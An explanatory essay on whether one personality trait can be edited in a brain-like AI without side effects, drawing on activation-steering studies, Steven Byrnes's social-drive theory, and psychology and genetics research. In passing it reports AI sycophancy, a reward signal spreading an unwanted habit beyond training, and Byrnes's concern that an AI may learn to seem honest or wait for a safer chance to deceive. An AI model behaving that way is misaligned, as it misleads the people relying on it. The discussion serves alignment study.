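# Changing one personality trait in a brain-like AI without disturbing the others

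## What would it mean to change one trait and nothing else?

Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) may want a system whose temperament differs from a person's in only one way, such as less jealousy, more caution or more empathy. Whether such a change is possible depends partly on engineering and partly on how personality works, so the evidence comes from genetics, pharmacology and psychology as well as AI research.

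A side effect can matter more than the change the designer wanted. Suppose a company makes a medical assistant more empathetic, and patients find it kinder. If the same adjustment makes the assistant agree with patients who have misread their symptoms, it has also made the assistant dangerous.

### Traits, settings and learned agents

A trait is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. Personality researchers most often describe people by five broad traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a proneness to negative emotion). Each covers several narrower traits, called facets. For example, extraversion includes sociability, assertiveness and energy. Jealousy, caution and empathy are not among the five.

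A setting is whatever a designer or experimenter changes directly, such as a number in a program or the dose of a drug. The distinction matters because these AI systems are learned agents, which acquire their behaviour through training instead of following rules written by a programmer. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the agent tries different actions and a reward function scores the results as good or bad. Over many trials, the agent comes to pursue what scores well.

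Brain-like AI is a hypothetical AI that would learn its knowledge and goals during its lifetime, as brains are thought to do. In a new version of his *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Steven Byrnes argues that the human brain runs a kind of reinforcement learning that researchers have not yet invented, with a reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. That reward function consists of innate drives, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Byrnes traces all human desires, including the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to these drives. He would take human social drives as a starting point for an AI's motives, though he writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that nobody yet knows what code would produce good motives.

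In a learned agent, a trait such as jealousy depends on both the reward function and training, so no single number in the code sets it. Suppose the reward function subtracts points whenever a rival gets something the agent lacks. The designer chooses the size of the penalty, but the agent learns who counts as a rival and how to respond. It may work harder, hoard, or sabotage the rival, depending on what increased its reward in training. The same penalty can therefore produce a spiteful agent in one training environment and an industrious one in another, and either may look free of jealousy when no rival is around. Halving the penalty changes one number in the program, but the designer can only find out how many behaviours change by measuring them. Genes pose a similar difficulty, since one variant often influences several traits (geneticists call this pleiotropy).

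### The cross-effect matrix

The measurements can be arranged in a cross-effect matrix, M, with a row for each trait and a column for each setting. The entry in row i and column j is how much trait i changes when setting j goes up by one unit. If s lists the changes to the settings and t lists the resulting changes in the traits, then t = Ms. The entries off the diagonal are the cross-effects. When they are all zero, setting j changes only trait j.

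Here is a small matrix with invented figures:

| | Penalty for causing harm, +1 | Cost of taking any action, +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 1 | 0.8 |
| Passivity | 0.8 | 1 |

Raising the harm penalty by 1 makes this agent more cautious by 1, as intended, but also more passive by 0.8. The designer can try to cancel the passivity by adjusting the other setting, the penalty on acting. If the harm penalty changes by a and the penalty on acting changes by b, caution rises by a + 0.8b, which must equal 1, and passivity rises by 0.8a + b, which must equal 0. The second equation gives b = −0.8a. Substituting that into the first leaves 0.36a = 1, so a is about 2.78 and b about −2.22. The designer must therefore raise the harm penalty nearly three times as far as before and lower the penalty on acting by more than two units. The combined change (the square root of the sum of the two squares) is about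 3.6 times as large as raising the harm penalty by 1 alone.

So even strong coupling does not by itself rule out a single-trait change. The change gets harder as the two columns become more alike. With 0.95 in place of 0.8, the designer needs settings of about 10.3 and −9.7, and small measurement errors begin to matter. If the true figure is 0.99 rather than 0.95, those settings raise caution by only 0.61 and also raise passivity by 0.41. At exactly 1, the two settings have the same effect, so the matrix is singular and no combination of settings can separate the traits.

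*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured a matrix of this kind in each of three small open-weight language models. The settings were steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal activity while it runs to strengthen or weaken a trait. The researchers steered toward one behaviour at a time at five strengths, had a separate model score the resulting text on 67 behaviours, and used the slope of each score against steering strength as the matrix entry. A single pattern, running from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. By a standard measure, the matrices had only 4.6 to 4.9 effective dimensions, which makes them close to singular. Only 47 to 52 of the 67 behaviours responded reliably to their own vector, so anyone trying to change one behaviour and hold the other 66 fixed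 would have fewer reliable settings than conditions to meet.

The invented matrix is symmetric, but real ones need not be. Ong and colleagues found that the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of the pairs where both were significant. Steering one model toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, while steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Pairs like this are easier to correct. If the 0.8 in the caution row above becomes −0.8, settings of 0.61 and −0.49 are enough.

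The calculation also assumes that effects are linear: doubling a setting doubles its effects, and combining two settings produces the sum of their separate effects. Ong and colleagues found only mild curvature, but they tested within the widest range of strengths that kept the text from degenerating. A compensating push three or four times as large could easily fall outside that range. They also applied one vector at a time, so their matrices don't show whether the effects of combined vectors add up.

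Effects in a larger model were much less regular. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a 35-billion-parameter model toward using tools such as web search more readily. At a strength of 2, the share of tasks with no tool calls rose from 38% to 58%. At a strength of 3, the model averaged 4.26 tool calls per task, compared with 1.34 without steering. A designer who had tested only the lower strength would have wrongly concluded that the steering reduced tool use.

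Some settings also have a minimum. A doctor cannot prescribe a negative dose, and if a designer cuts a cost of action of 1 by 2.22, it becomes a bonus for acting, which is a different incentive. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen et al., 2026) takes another approach. For a chosen steering direction, its method looks for the least disruptive push that still achieves a given amount of change, using data on which directions in the model's activity cause more damage when disturbed. This should shrink the cross-effects, but is not guaranteed to remove them.

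### What a side effect can damage

The matrix most directly records damage to other traits. In the matrices of Ong and colleagues, between a third and a half of all pairs of behaviours showed a significant cross-effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for every behaviour steered. The median side effect moved a score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) found in *SteeringSafety* that the pattern depends on the combination of steering method, model and target, so a matrix measured on one system is a poor guide to another. In their tests, social behaviour and moral or political judgement suffered the largest side effects, while reasoning held up well. This is a problem for anyone who wants to adjust jealousy or empathy, because the traits most at risk are closely related to the target.

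A model can become less competent even when the target trait changes as intended. Bas and Novak (2025), in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, compared steering a model with instructing it to show a trait. Steering matched or beat instructions on personality traits, but across all their trials coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under instructions. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) looks for the intervention that changes a behaviour most while keeping losses on protected capability tests under a fixed limit.

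A loss of competence can also look like a change in a trait. When Yap applied a vector meant to alter the model's willingness to take risks, the model asked its user for help less often but did not act on its own any more often, and in 70% of tasks it called no tools. Someone who counted only risky actions might have mistaken this for caution.

Damage is hardest to catch in situations nobody tested. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case from ChatGPT, which for a time offered users a "Nerdy" personality. One reward signal used to train that personality tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as the habit grew there, it grew by nearly the same proportion in training samples without those instructions. Some of the model's own answers then went back into its training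 data, which reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, mentioned the creatures more than its predecessor did. A more harmful habit, such as yielding to angry customers, could spread the same way. A brain-like AI would keep learning after release, so untested situations would continue to change its traits as well as reveal them.

### Correlation across people and the effect of a change

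Filling in the matrix from existing personality data can produce serious errors, including effects with the wrong sign. Even if cautious people also tend to be anxious, making an agent more cautious could make it less anxious.

In typical data, faster people are often more accurate than slower people, yet one person who tries to go faster makes more mistakes. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* offers a general explanation: two kinds of performance draw on one resource, such as attention. People with plenty of attention do well on both, but any one person who devotes more of it to speed has less left for accuracy. Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, give two conditions under which patterns across people carry over to individuals: every individual must follow the same statistical model, and that model must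 stay the same over time. A designer who changes a setting deliberately breaks the second condition. In the study's brain scans of more than 4,000 children doing a task that required them to stop an action, links between brain activity and performance often reversed between the group and individual levels.

Emotional tendencies show the same gap. *Person, Population, Mechanism* describes an analysis of six samples by Fisher and colleagues, in which people who felt more fear also avoided more. When people were followed over time, one subgroup showed no link between fear and avoidance, and a few individuals were more likely to approach a situation when afraid. Even data that follow people over time record only how moods change on their own, so they can't supply an entry in the matrix, which has to come from an intervention.

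*Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* (Olaru, Stieger and colleagues, 2022) followed 110 volunteers who wanted to become more extraverted and used a smartphone coach for three months. Their self-reported sociability rose by 0.89 standard deviations, a very large change. Assertiveness rose by 0.12 and energy by 0.20, and neither change was statistically significant. Psychologists group these facets under extraversion because people high in one tend to be high in the others, but here sociability rose largely without the other two. The volunteers chose their own goal and may have practised mainly the part they cared about, and only 36% of everyone who enrolled in the programme completed the second questionnaire. Some facets also shifted in people who were working on a different trait, which suggests spillover.

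In language models, by contrast, interventions can tie together behaviours that ordinarily vary separately. When Ong and colleagues scored unsteered text on their 67 behaviours, the leading pattern explained only 8.6–10% of the variance, compared with about 64% in the matrices they obtained by steering. Correlation was also an unreliable guide to the effects of intervention in Yap's work, where the signals behind the risk vector and the tool-use vector predicted their traits almost equally well, but only the tool-use vector produced the intended behaviour.

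### Questionnaires and behaviour

Changing one trait and nothing else assumes that the traits can be measured, but the two usual methods, self-reports and behavioural tests, often disagree. *Measures of empathy and compassion*, a review of tests, cites a meta-analysis of 85 studies and 14,327 people in which self-reported scores for cognitive empathy (understanding what others think and feel) explained about 1% of the variance in behavioural tests of the same ability. *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response*, an experiment with simulated heights, found no correlation between how much people said they sought thrills and how much they sought them in the simulation. The paper also notes similar disagreements for impulsivity and risk preference, which bear directly on caution.

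A questionnaire can be a better measure than a behavioural task. Among pupils at low-income French schools, *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* found that teachers' ratings tracked school outcomes better than a behavioural task did. One reason the two can disagree is that a questionnaire measures what someone is usually like, while a task captures one performance, often the best the person can manage. A trait is a tendency across many situations, so a single task is weak evidence of one. Results also depend on who does the rating. In the study by Olaru and colleagues, friends and relatives of the volunteers who wanted more extraversion reported a rise in the volunteers' assertiveness by six months but no significant change in their sociability. The volunteers reported nearly the reverse about themselves.

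The gap can be wider still in language models, because a model can describe a personality fluently without acting on it. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models personality questionnaires and then tasks adapted from psychology. Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a behaviour were significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in humans, against 50% expected by chance. They then instructed the models to be agreeable and tested for sycophancy, measured as switching an answer on a moral dilemma after hearing that the user disagrees. Self-reported agreeableness clearly distinguished the instructed models from the others (regression coefficient 3.95), but sycophancy barely did (0.03). The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the largest matched human patterns better than the small ones, so newer systems may be more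 consistent. But a designer who relied on the questionnaire would have entered a large number in the matrix for a change that hardly showed in the models' behaviour.

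## Could a brain-like AI have compassion without spite?

Steven Byrnes has proposed giving a brain-like AI the innate drives behind human compassion but not the ones behind spite, which make an enemy's suffering feel good. If his theory of the human brain is right, programmers could do this by keeping one number positive. The theory is speculative, though, and even if it is right, the edit could have side effects.

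### How the proposal works

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts out knowing nothing and learns everything a person knows. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds the innate drives and follows rules that the genes specify. In an AI, programmers would write the reward function and could put anything they liked in it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes calls this choice by far the most important place they could intervene.

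A drive for compassion has to respond to other people's feelings, which the steering part cannot detect directly. What a person knows about a friend called Zoe is stored in the learning part as patterns of activity without labels. Genes cannot specify which pattern means that Zoe is in pain, because the pattern forms during the person's lifetime. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes suggests that the brain solves this problem by briefly reusing the machinery for the person's own feelings:

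1. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to signs of another person, such as a face or a voice. With experience, merely thinking about someone comes to trigger the same response.
2. For a fraction of a second, this response draws attention away from the person's own bodily sensations. The part of the cortex that represents feelings then settles on whatever fits the current thought, which is about Zoe. If Zoe looks hurt, it represents hurt.
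3. A predictor, which has learned from the person's own experience to recognise displeasure in the cortex, picks up the pattern and signals displeasure to the steering part.
4. Because the detectors have just signalled another person, the steering part treats the displeasure as Zoe's and computes a reward.

Byrnes calls this brief reading of someone else's feelings a transient empathetic simulation. It is much shallower than everyday empathy and may be only a learned association between Zoe and a feeling. It works only if the predictor stops learning while the person's attention is on Zoe. Otherwise the predictor would learn that the person feels no pain of their own when Zoe is in pain, and would stop responding to hers.

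Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special machinery and arises naturally once a brain has learned which situations are rewarding. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. If Millidge is right, an AI would acquire some empathy whether or not its designers built it into the reward function. Byrnes's argument is stronger if the AI never stops learning, since further experience would keep correcting any feeling that failed to predict a reward.

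Two more quantities determine the reward. The friend-or-enemy parameter, f, is positive when the person regards Zoe as a friend and negative when they regard her as an enemy. Arousal, a, measures how much seems to be at stake, so a boss's mood usually counts for more than a neighbour's. If p is how pleased Zoe seems, with negative values for displeasure, then a simplified version of Byrnes's circuit is:

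reward = f × a × p

Suppose that Zoe is suffering, so p = −2, and that a = 1. If f = 1, the reward is −2, and the person wants her suffering to stop. If f = −1, the reward is +2, and the person enjoys it.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the circuit's output into four social rewards, based on the sign of f and whether the other person is thinking about the agent.

| | Other person is not thinking about the agent | Other person is thinking about the agent |
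|---|---|---|
| Friend (f positive) | Sympathy reward: wanting friends to be happy | Approval reward: wanting friends to like and admire the agent |
| Enemy (f negative) | Schadenfreude reward: wanting enemies to suffer | Provocation reward: wanting to pick fights with enemies |

### Keeping the parameter positive

If f is always positive, the reward always has the same sign as p. Another person's suffering can then never feel good through this circuit, so schadenfreude and provocation rewards disappear. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes calls this easy and obvious to do and thinks it may be a good idea. He does not expect it to make an AI passive toward cruelty, because sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning would be enough to make it stand up to a bully.

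The formula implies a side effect that Byrnes does not discuss. When people come to see someone as an enemy, they also stop feeling sympathy for that person and stop wanting their approval. An AI with f fixed would respond to a swindler's tears as it would to a friend's, and would want the swindler to like it. Byrnes notes in *Social drives 1* that caring about people's feelings lets them manipulate you by displaying the right ones. Designers could reduce the AI's arousal toward particular people, and Byrnes suggests using video classifiers to choose whose approval it wants, but the designers would have to know in advance whom to exclude.

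Byrnes himself worries about the predictor in step 3, which learns from the agent's own feelings. An AI that has never felt spite has no examples from which to learn to recognise it in others. If one colleague relishes another's failure, the AI may misjudge how pleased the first is, or how hurt the second would be to find out, and its sympathy would then respond to feelings that neither of them has. Removing spite could therefore damage compassion. Byrnes raises this possibility for any major human emotion, but doesn't estimate how serious the damage would be. In his circuit, sympathy needs only a reading of pleasure or displeasure, and an AI without spite would still feel both, so the damage might be limited to situations where someone's spite matters.

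He suggests several workarounds, such as keeping spite at a very low level or including it only during training. His theory somewhat supports the training option, because he thinks desires fade once the rewards behind them stop. But the AI would still go through a spiteful period, and its ability to recognise spite might fade too as its concepts changed.

Another option is to leave spite out and find a different way of recognising emotions. The AI could watch many videos of people and form its own concepts of what they feel, and programmers could then find those concepts inside the system and label them. Byrnes leans toward this approach but sees a dilemma. If programmers keep updating the AI from labelled examples, it will eventually face situations where the labels no longer match what the programmers intended. If they stop updating it, the AI will go on learning until the old labels lose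 their meaning. He also thinks the work would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions, which does not exist.

### Jealousy, envy and fairness

When Byrnes first wrote about editing social drives, in 2022, he guessed that one innate circuit produces jealousy and schadenfreude and that a largely separate one produces compassion. If so, designers might turn off the first and turn compassion up beyond the human range. But he also thought that the sense of fairness might develop from the same innate reactions as jealousy. A child who minds getting the smallest slice of cake may grow into an adult who minds when anyone does. An AI without those reactions might have no desire for fairness or equality.

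He revised the text in January 2026, removing the passage about fairness and changing the example to schadenfreude and picking fights. He says these are separable from compassion, and his confidence is based on the theory he had developed in the meantime. In 2022 he asked what the side effects would be. He now expects some, thinks there may be workarounds, and calls the situation a bit of a mess. He adds that some other helpful and harmful drives may be impossible to separate.

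He also says, in a reply to a commenter on *Social drives 1*, that he no longer considers envy a social instinct. He now thinks it is a form of craving, the frustration people feel when something they badly want is on their mind and out of reach. Someone who loves juice and has none is frustrated to see Sally drink it, just as they would be by a juice shortage at lunchtime. The social part comes afterwards, when Sally starts to seem like an enemy because she is causing an unpleasant feeling, and the person looks for an excuse to blame her.

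If this is right, human envy has no separate setting that could be adjusted. Reducing it at the source would mean reducing frustrated craving in general, and an AI that was less bothered by not getting what it wanted might also give up more easily. Keeping f positive would act only on the later stage, so the AI would still be frustrated but would not come to see Sally as an enemy. An artificial agent could be built differently. For example, researchers have given simulated agents an explicit penalty for having less than others.

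The revision doesn't settle the link with fairness. If a sense of fairness comes from frustration at having less, an AI with ordinary cravings would still have that frustration. If it depends on anger at people who take more than their share, keeping f positive could weaken it. Byrnes had little evidence to draw on when he made the conjecture. A reader asked him at the time for research on the brain circuits behind jealousy, and he replied that he didn't think any existed. The same reader argued that the cortex strongly influences how jealousy shows itself, and Byrnes agreed that learning and culture play a part.

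### Does the brain keep these drives apart?

Nobody has located the circuit that Byrnes describes. He expects the friend-or-enemy parameter to consist of two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, probably in the medial hypothalamus, but says he doesn't know exactly where. The most closely related experiments are on sex and aggression in mice.

In 2014, Hyosang Lee and colleagues used light to activate one genetically marked population of neurons in the hypothalamus of male mice. Strong stimulation made the mice attack, while weaker stimulation made them sniff and mount other mice of either sex. Turning up the light during an encounter could change mounting into attack. Turning a drive down may therefore produce a different behaviour instead of less of the same one. But stronger light also activated more of the neurons, so the population could have contained separate groups for the two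 behaviours.

Later work found more separation between mating and aggression. In 2021, Tomomi Karigo and colleagues reported that male mice make ultrasonic calls when they mount females but usually mount other males silently, and that silent mounting is mostly aggressive. Stimulating neurons in a different part of the hypothalamus produced mounting with calls, and could turn an attack on another male into mounting with calls. Stimulating the neurons from the 2014 experiment produced silent mounting. Much of what had looked like mating in that experiment may therefore have been mild aggression.

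The two populations also appeared to suppress each other, much as Byrnes expects the friend and enemy neurons to do. That arrangement makes the drives separable, but it also means that silencing one population stops it from suppressing the other. If compassion and spite work the same way, removing spite would strengthen compassion even if nobody changed compassion's setting. Neither experiment tested anything like compassion, so it is unknown whether they do.

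In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes cites a study in which rats released other rats from restraints, but only when they felt friendly toward them. He found no clear evidence either way on whether rats make plans to hurt rats they hate, as opposed to simply threatening or attacking them. If they don't, rats could be a natural example of compassion without spite. He also gives a simpler explanation for the helping, that rats may just find the squeak of a happy rat rewarding.

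Even a well-separated circuit can have several effects. Byrnes gives the example of a hypothalamic drive that researchers understand fairly well, a group of neurons that responds to undernourishment. These neurons produce hunger, make food rewarding, and reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. An animal that lost them would lose all of those responses. A programmer could copy the reward for food and leave out the rest, so in this respect an AI may be easier to edit than an animal.

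The commenter on *Social drives 1* pointed out that people admire rivals and feel compassion for enemies, which seems to contradict the table of four rewards. The commenter cited a survey in Afghanistan in which 65% of respondents said they would save a surrendering enemy combatant who had killed someone close to them. Byrnes replied that the friend-or-enemy parameter can flip within a second or two as attention shifts between aspects of a person. He thinks people can feel admiration and schadenfreude toward the same person in quick succession, but not at the same instant.

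The commenter replied that Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to his model as he went along, and proposed experiments to test it. One would record people's facial muscles while prompts drew attention to someone's admirable and blameworthy sides in turn. Byrnes said much of his answer was low-confidence brainstorming. He also doubted such experiments would settle much, because he could easily explain either result.

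This is a real weakness in the theory, because a parameter that can change sign to fit any counterexample predicts very little about how people will behave. The objection is weaker against the AI design, where f would be a number that programmers set and could inspect. But if the theory is wrong about people, human compassion is not evidence that the design would work. Byrnes still presents the theory as a sketch in the preprint version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026).

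### How strong should sympathy be?

A designer who left out spite would still have to choose how strong to make sympathy. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues that an AI with nothing but sympathy reward would pursue other people's pleasure ruthlessly, perhaps by strapping them to tables and giving them heroin. At the other extreme, sympathy could be too weak to change any decision. He reasons that there should be a range in between where sympathy has an important effect without overriding every other aim, but he says that where this range lies is an open question.

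The two extremes do not guarantee that such a range exists. Suppose an AI multiplies the good feeling an action would cause by a sympathy weight, w, and acts only if the result is greater than the setback to its other aims. In this invented example, helping a stranger creates 2 units of good feeling and sets back the other aims by 1, so the AI helps only if w is above 0.5. Secretly putting an antidepressant in an unhappy man's drink creates 4 units but breaks a norm that the AI values at 10, so it refrains as long as w is below 2.5. Any weight between 0.5 and 2.5 leads to the right decision in both cases.

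Now suppose a new drug would create 40 units of good feeling. The AI refrains from secretly using it only if w is below 0.25, and at that weight it no longer helps the stranger. No single weight gets all three decisions right. A more capable AI would probably discover more options like the new drug, so a weight that worked in testing could fail later. Byrnes hopes the AI's other motives would make it look ahead too. An AI that took pride in respecting people's wishes might notice that its plans were moving toward overriding them, and stop.

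More sympathy can also make an agent more callous. A sympathetic person finds other people's suffering unpleasant, which gives them a reason to help but also a reason to avoid noticing it. According to *Social drives 1*, people do this by looking away, ceasing to see the sufferer as a person, deciding that the sufferer is unimportant or is really doing fine, or coming to see them as an enemy. Keeping f positive would block only the last of these. Byrnes thinks that people resist the temptation partly because they like to think of themselves as compassionate, a motive he attributes to approval reward. An AI with strong sympathy and weak approval reward might learn to avoid people in distress.

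Sympathy can also be misdirected. Someone may help the person in front of them at someone else's expense, or make that person feel better now in a way that harms them later. In principle, an AI could even spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would tune the AI's innate detectors to respond to people and not to animals, arguing that animals would still do well to the extent that people want them to. That is another setting, and it would affect how the AI treats animals whose welfare people neglect.

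### What approval reward brings with it

Byrnes relies on approval reward to restrain sympathy, though he finds its effects harder to predict. He argues that approval reward comes from the same circuit as compassion. That circuit responds especially strongly when somebody makes eye contact with the agent, turns to face it or calls out to it, all moments when that person is thinking about the agent. The agent therefore learns to want people to feel good when they think about it.

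Many kinds of behaviour can win approval. A child can please her parents by following their rules, but also by showing off or letting her brother take the blame for a broken vase. The reward is the same each time, so a single drive leads to following norms, seeking status and avoiding blame. With experience, people come to imagine approval even when they are alone, and this develops into pride in being a certain kind of person. Byrnes wants an AI to have this pride because it can make someone honest when nobody is checking. He argues that fear of being caught would not be enough, since a merely risk-averse AI would wait for a safer opportunity to be dishonest.

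Increasing approval reward would therefore strengthen status-seeking along with norm-following. The balance would depend on what the AI learned, and Byrnes expects it to learn the less desirable behavior more easily. An AI that predicts people's reactions will learn to seem honest before it learns to value honesty. Programmers could choose whose approval it wanted but would have little control over which of that person's preferences it tried to satisfy.

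He prefers to take a less direct route and give the AI a strong innate dislike of confusion. It would then enjoy understanding things, admire people who explain them well, and come to take pride in doing the same. He bases this partly on his own temperament, admits that it looks convoluted, and is unsure how part of it would work.

Sympathy and approval rewards come from the same circuit, so strengthening it should increase both. Yet Byrnes's impression is that some people are much more compassionate than they are eager for admiration, and others the reverse. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he explains this difference by what triggers the circuit. Someone who barely reacts to people across the room but reacts reliably to eye contact will mostly learn to want admiration. He suggests that many autistic people instead react strongly to people in the distance but avoid eye contact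 because they find it overwhelming, so they develop a weaker wish for admiration and fairly typical compassion.

The theory also implies that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, should tend to care more about status relative to compassion. Byrnes says he has not checked this and does not consider it a strong prediction.

The explanation suggests a way to adjust an AI's sympathy reward and approval reward separately. Byrnes notes that watching videos can produce sympathy reward but not approval reward, since the people in them are not reacting to the AI, while live conversation can produce both. In the cross-effect matrix, circuit strength moves sympathy and approval together, and the mix of video and conversation changes the balance between them. A designer who could measure both effects could combine the two settings to raise sympathy without changing approval.

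### Outside the human range

Byrnes thinks an AI with human-like drives could be compassionate and trustworthy, mainly because some people are. If the AI is within the human range in every respect, he argues, designers can observe how people behave and expect the same of it. Otherwise, they need to understand how innate drives and life experience combine to produce moral motives, and nobody understands this in enough detail.

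An AI with no spite at all, or with more compassion than any person has, would need the more difficult argument. The edit makes an existing problem worse, since according to Byrnes an unedited AI would need that argument too. It would probably not grow up with a human body in a human community, it might be far more intelligent than anyone alive, and its designers would probably have copied the relevant brain circuits incompletely.

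How much worse depends on the size of the edit. Some people show very little spite, so a designer who aimed for their level could study them. But their kindness may depend on how low spite combines with their other drives. Their circumstances matter too, because people who behave well usually live among others with similar power who can catch them when they don't. Byrnes was long unsure whether kindness would survive without that check. He now thinks it can, but only in certain conditions.

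A human-like upbringing would bring the AI closer to the human range in one respect. In 2017, David Jilk and colleagues proposed giving a brain-like AI human social drives and then raising it in a loving family. Byrnes agrees that the drives have to come first, since people who lovingly raise chimpanzees or wolves still sometimes get mauled. He thinks the plan would probably work but doubts that it is practical. If an AI could learn 1,000 times as fast as a person, it could get twenty years of experience in about a week, but thousands of hours of conversation with a family would then take up most of the training time. Its upbringing would also matter less as it kept learning from the outside world.

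Byrnes says in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that differences in the strength of people's innate drives and reflexes can explain differences in personality, and he plans to test this idea against the large body of research on personality. A successful theory would help designers work out which drives to adjust to get, for example, an AI that seeks the truth instead of telling people what they want to hear. He accepts that culture matters but thinks genes have a large influence on what adults want. He compares the genes to an AI's source code and the adult's dispositions to the trained model, and says that no one yet understands in detail how one leads to the other.

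## Do genes influence human traits one at a time?

Genetic variants, the places where people's DNA differs, are the closest thing humans have to built-in settings. Most variants that affect personality seem to affect other things too. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Genomics*, give the example of externalising behaviour, a tendency towards impulsiveness and rule-breaking. One large study linked 579 variants to it, 93% of them in parts of the genome already linked to something else. One of the variants is also associated with how heart rate recovers after exercise.

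Even with this much overlap, it may still be possible to change one trait alone, depending on how each variant comes to affect two traits and in which directions.

### Two kinds of pleiotropy

A variant can act on two traits separately. For example, it might alter a protein that two brain circuits use, one for fear and one for appetite. Geneticists call this horizontal pleiotropy. In vertical pleiotropy, the variant acts on one trait, and that trait affects the other. For example, variants that change how the body breaks down nicotine affect how much people smoke, which affects their risk of lung cancer.

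Vertical and horizontal pleiotropy look the same in a table of associations, but the difference matters to someone who wants to change a trait without changing genes. In vertical pleiotropy, one trait affects another, so a smoker who quits lowers his risk of cancer whatever his genes. In horizontal pleiotropy, the variant affects each trait separately, so a drug that acted only on the fear circuit would not change appetite, even though the variant changes both. Horizontal pleiotropy occurs because functions in the body happen to share parts, and a machine built from different parts might avoid it. Vertical pleiotropy is more likely to appear in a machine too, because it depends on how the traits affect each other.

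### How researchers measure the overlap

Most of the evidence comes from genome-wide association studies. Researchers collect DNA and a trait score, usually based on a questionnaire, from as many people as they can. They then test one variant at a time. Each person carries zero, one or two copies of the variant, and the researchers estimate how much the score changes with each copy, after adjusting for age, sex and ancestry. A study may test ten million variants, so an ordinary significance threshold would produce a huge number of false positives. By convention, researchers treat a variant as linked to the trait only if chance alone would produce so strong a link less than once in 20 million tests.

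Each genetic variant has a tiny effect, so the first studies, with thousands of people, found nothing for most traits. Earlier claims about single genes, such as one linking a serotonin gene to anxiety, were largely false positives. Schwaba and colleagues put the turning point at samples of about half a million people.

To compare two traits, researchers line up the two lists of effects. If bᵢ is the effect of variant i on the first trait, cᵢ is its effect on the second, and the effects on each trait average zero, then the genetic correlation is:

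r = Σ bᵢcᵢ / √(Σ bᵢ² × Σ cᵢ²)

*Cross-trait assortative mating is widespread and inflates genetic correlation estimates* (Border, Athanasiadis and colleagues, 2022) defines the similarity of genetic effects this way. The two lists include every variant, even those with no effect on either trait, and can come from studies of entirely different people. Real estimates must also correct for sampling error and for neighbouring variants that people inherit together.

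A correlation of zero can hide a great deal of sharing. Here is an invented genome with four variants:

| Variant | Effect of one copy on caution | Effect of one copy on anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 |
| B | −1 | −1 |
| C | +1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | +1 |

Multiplying across the rows gives 1, 1, −1 and −1, which add up to zero. The genetic correlation is therefore zero, as it would be for two traits with no variants in common, even though all four variants affect both traits.

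If caution and anxiety shared no variants, any edit that raised caution would leave anxiety unchanged. In the invented genome, changing any one variant changes both traits. But adding one copy each of A and C raises caution by 2 and leaves anxiety unchanged, because their effects on anxiety cancel.

A correlation above zero between two traits need not prevent an editor from changing one without the other. Suppose the editor could adjust every variant by any amount, and the effects added up. Raising one trait while holding the other fixed would then take a total change 1/√(1 − r²) times as large as raising it without that restriction, where r is the correlation. That is 1.15 times as large at a correlation of 0.5, 1.67 times at 0.8, and about 7 times at 0.99. These are best cases, since real variants come in whole copies and each further trait the editor wants to protect adds another condition.

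Opposing effects occur in real genomes too. *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* (Gupta, Galimberti and colleagues, 2024) found several regions where two traits were correlated in the opposite direction to their genome-wide correlation. The genome-wide correlation between neuroticism and openness was −0.01, but the paper contradicts itself on whether the two are correlated in particular regions despite this. It reports no local correlation between them, then lists them among the pairs with the most correlated regions.

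### The Big Five

Gupta and colleagues combined data from American veterans with earlier studies, for a total of between 237,390 and 682,688 people for each of the Big Five traits. They found 208 regions of the genome linked to neuroticism and between 2 and 14 for each of the other traits, partly because neuroticism had the largest sample. The strongest genetic correlation, −0.51, was between neuroticism and agreeableness. Variants linked to more negative emotion also tend to be linked to being less trusting and quicker to find fault. By the formula above, an ideal editor could lower neuroticism without changing agreeableness, but the edit would have to be about 16% larger than if the two traits were genetically uncorrelated.

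Neuroticism is more closely tied to emotional problems, with genetic correlations of 0.80 with taking medication for anxiety, 0.70 with irritability and 0.68 with depression. These correlations are high partly because neuroticism questionnaires ask about worry and low mood. When the researchers statistically removed the genetic influences on depression, only 42 of the 208 regions for neuroticism still passed the threshold, compared with 96 when they removed those on anxiety instead. So part of neuroticism seems to vary separately from each condition.

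Ordinary personality data can miss this kind of overlap. In a study of up to 1.14 million people, Schwaba and colleagues found that openness had positive genetic correlations with nearly all the psychiatric disorders they examined. Yet comparisons between people with and without a disorder typically show no link with openness. One possible reason is that the shared genetic variants raise openness only in people who never become ill.

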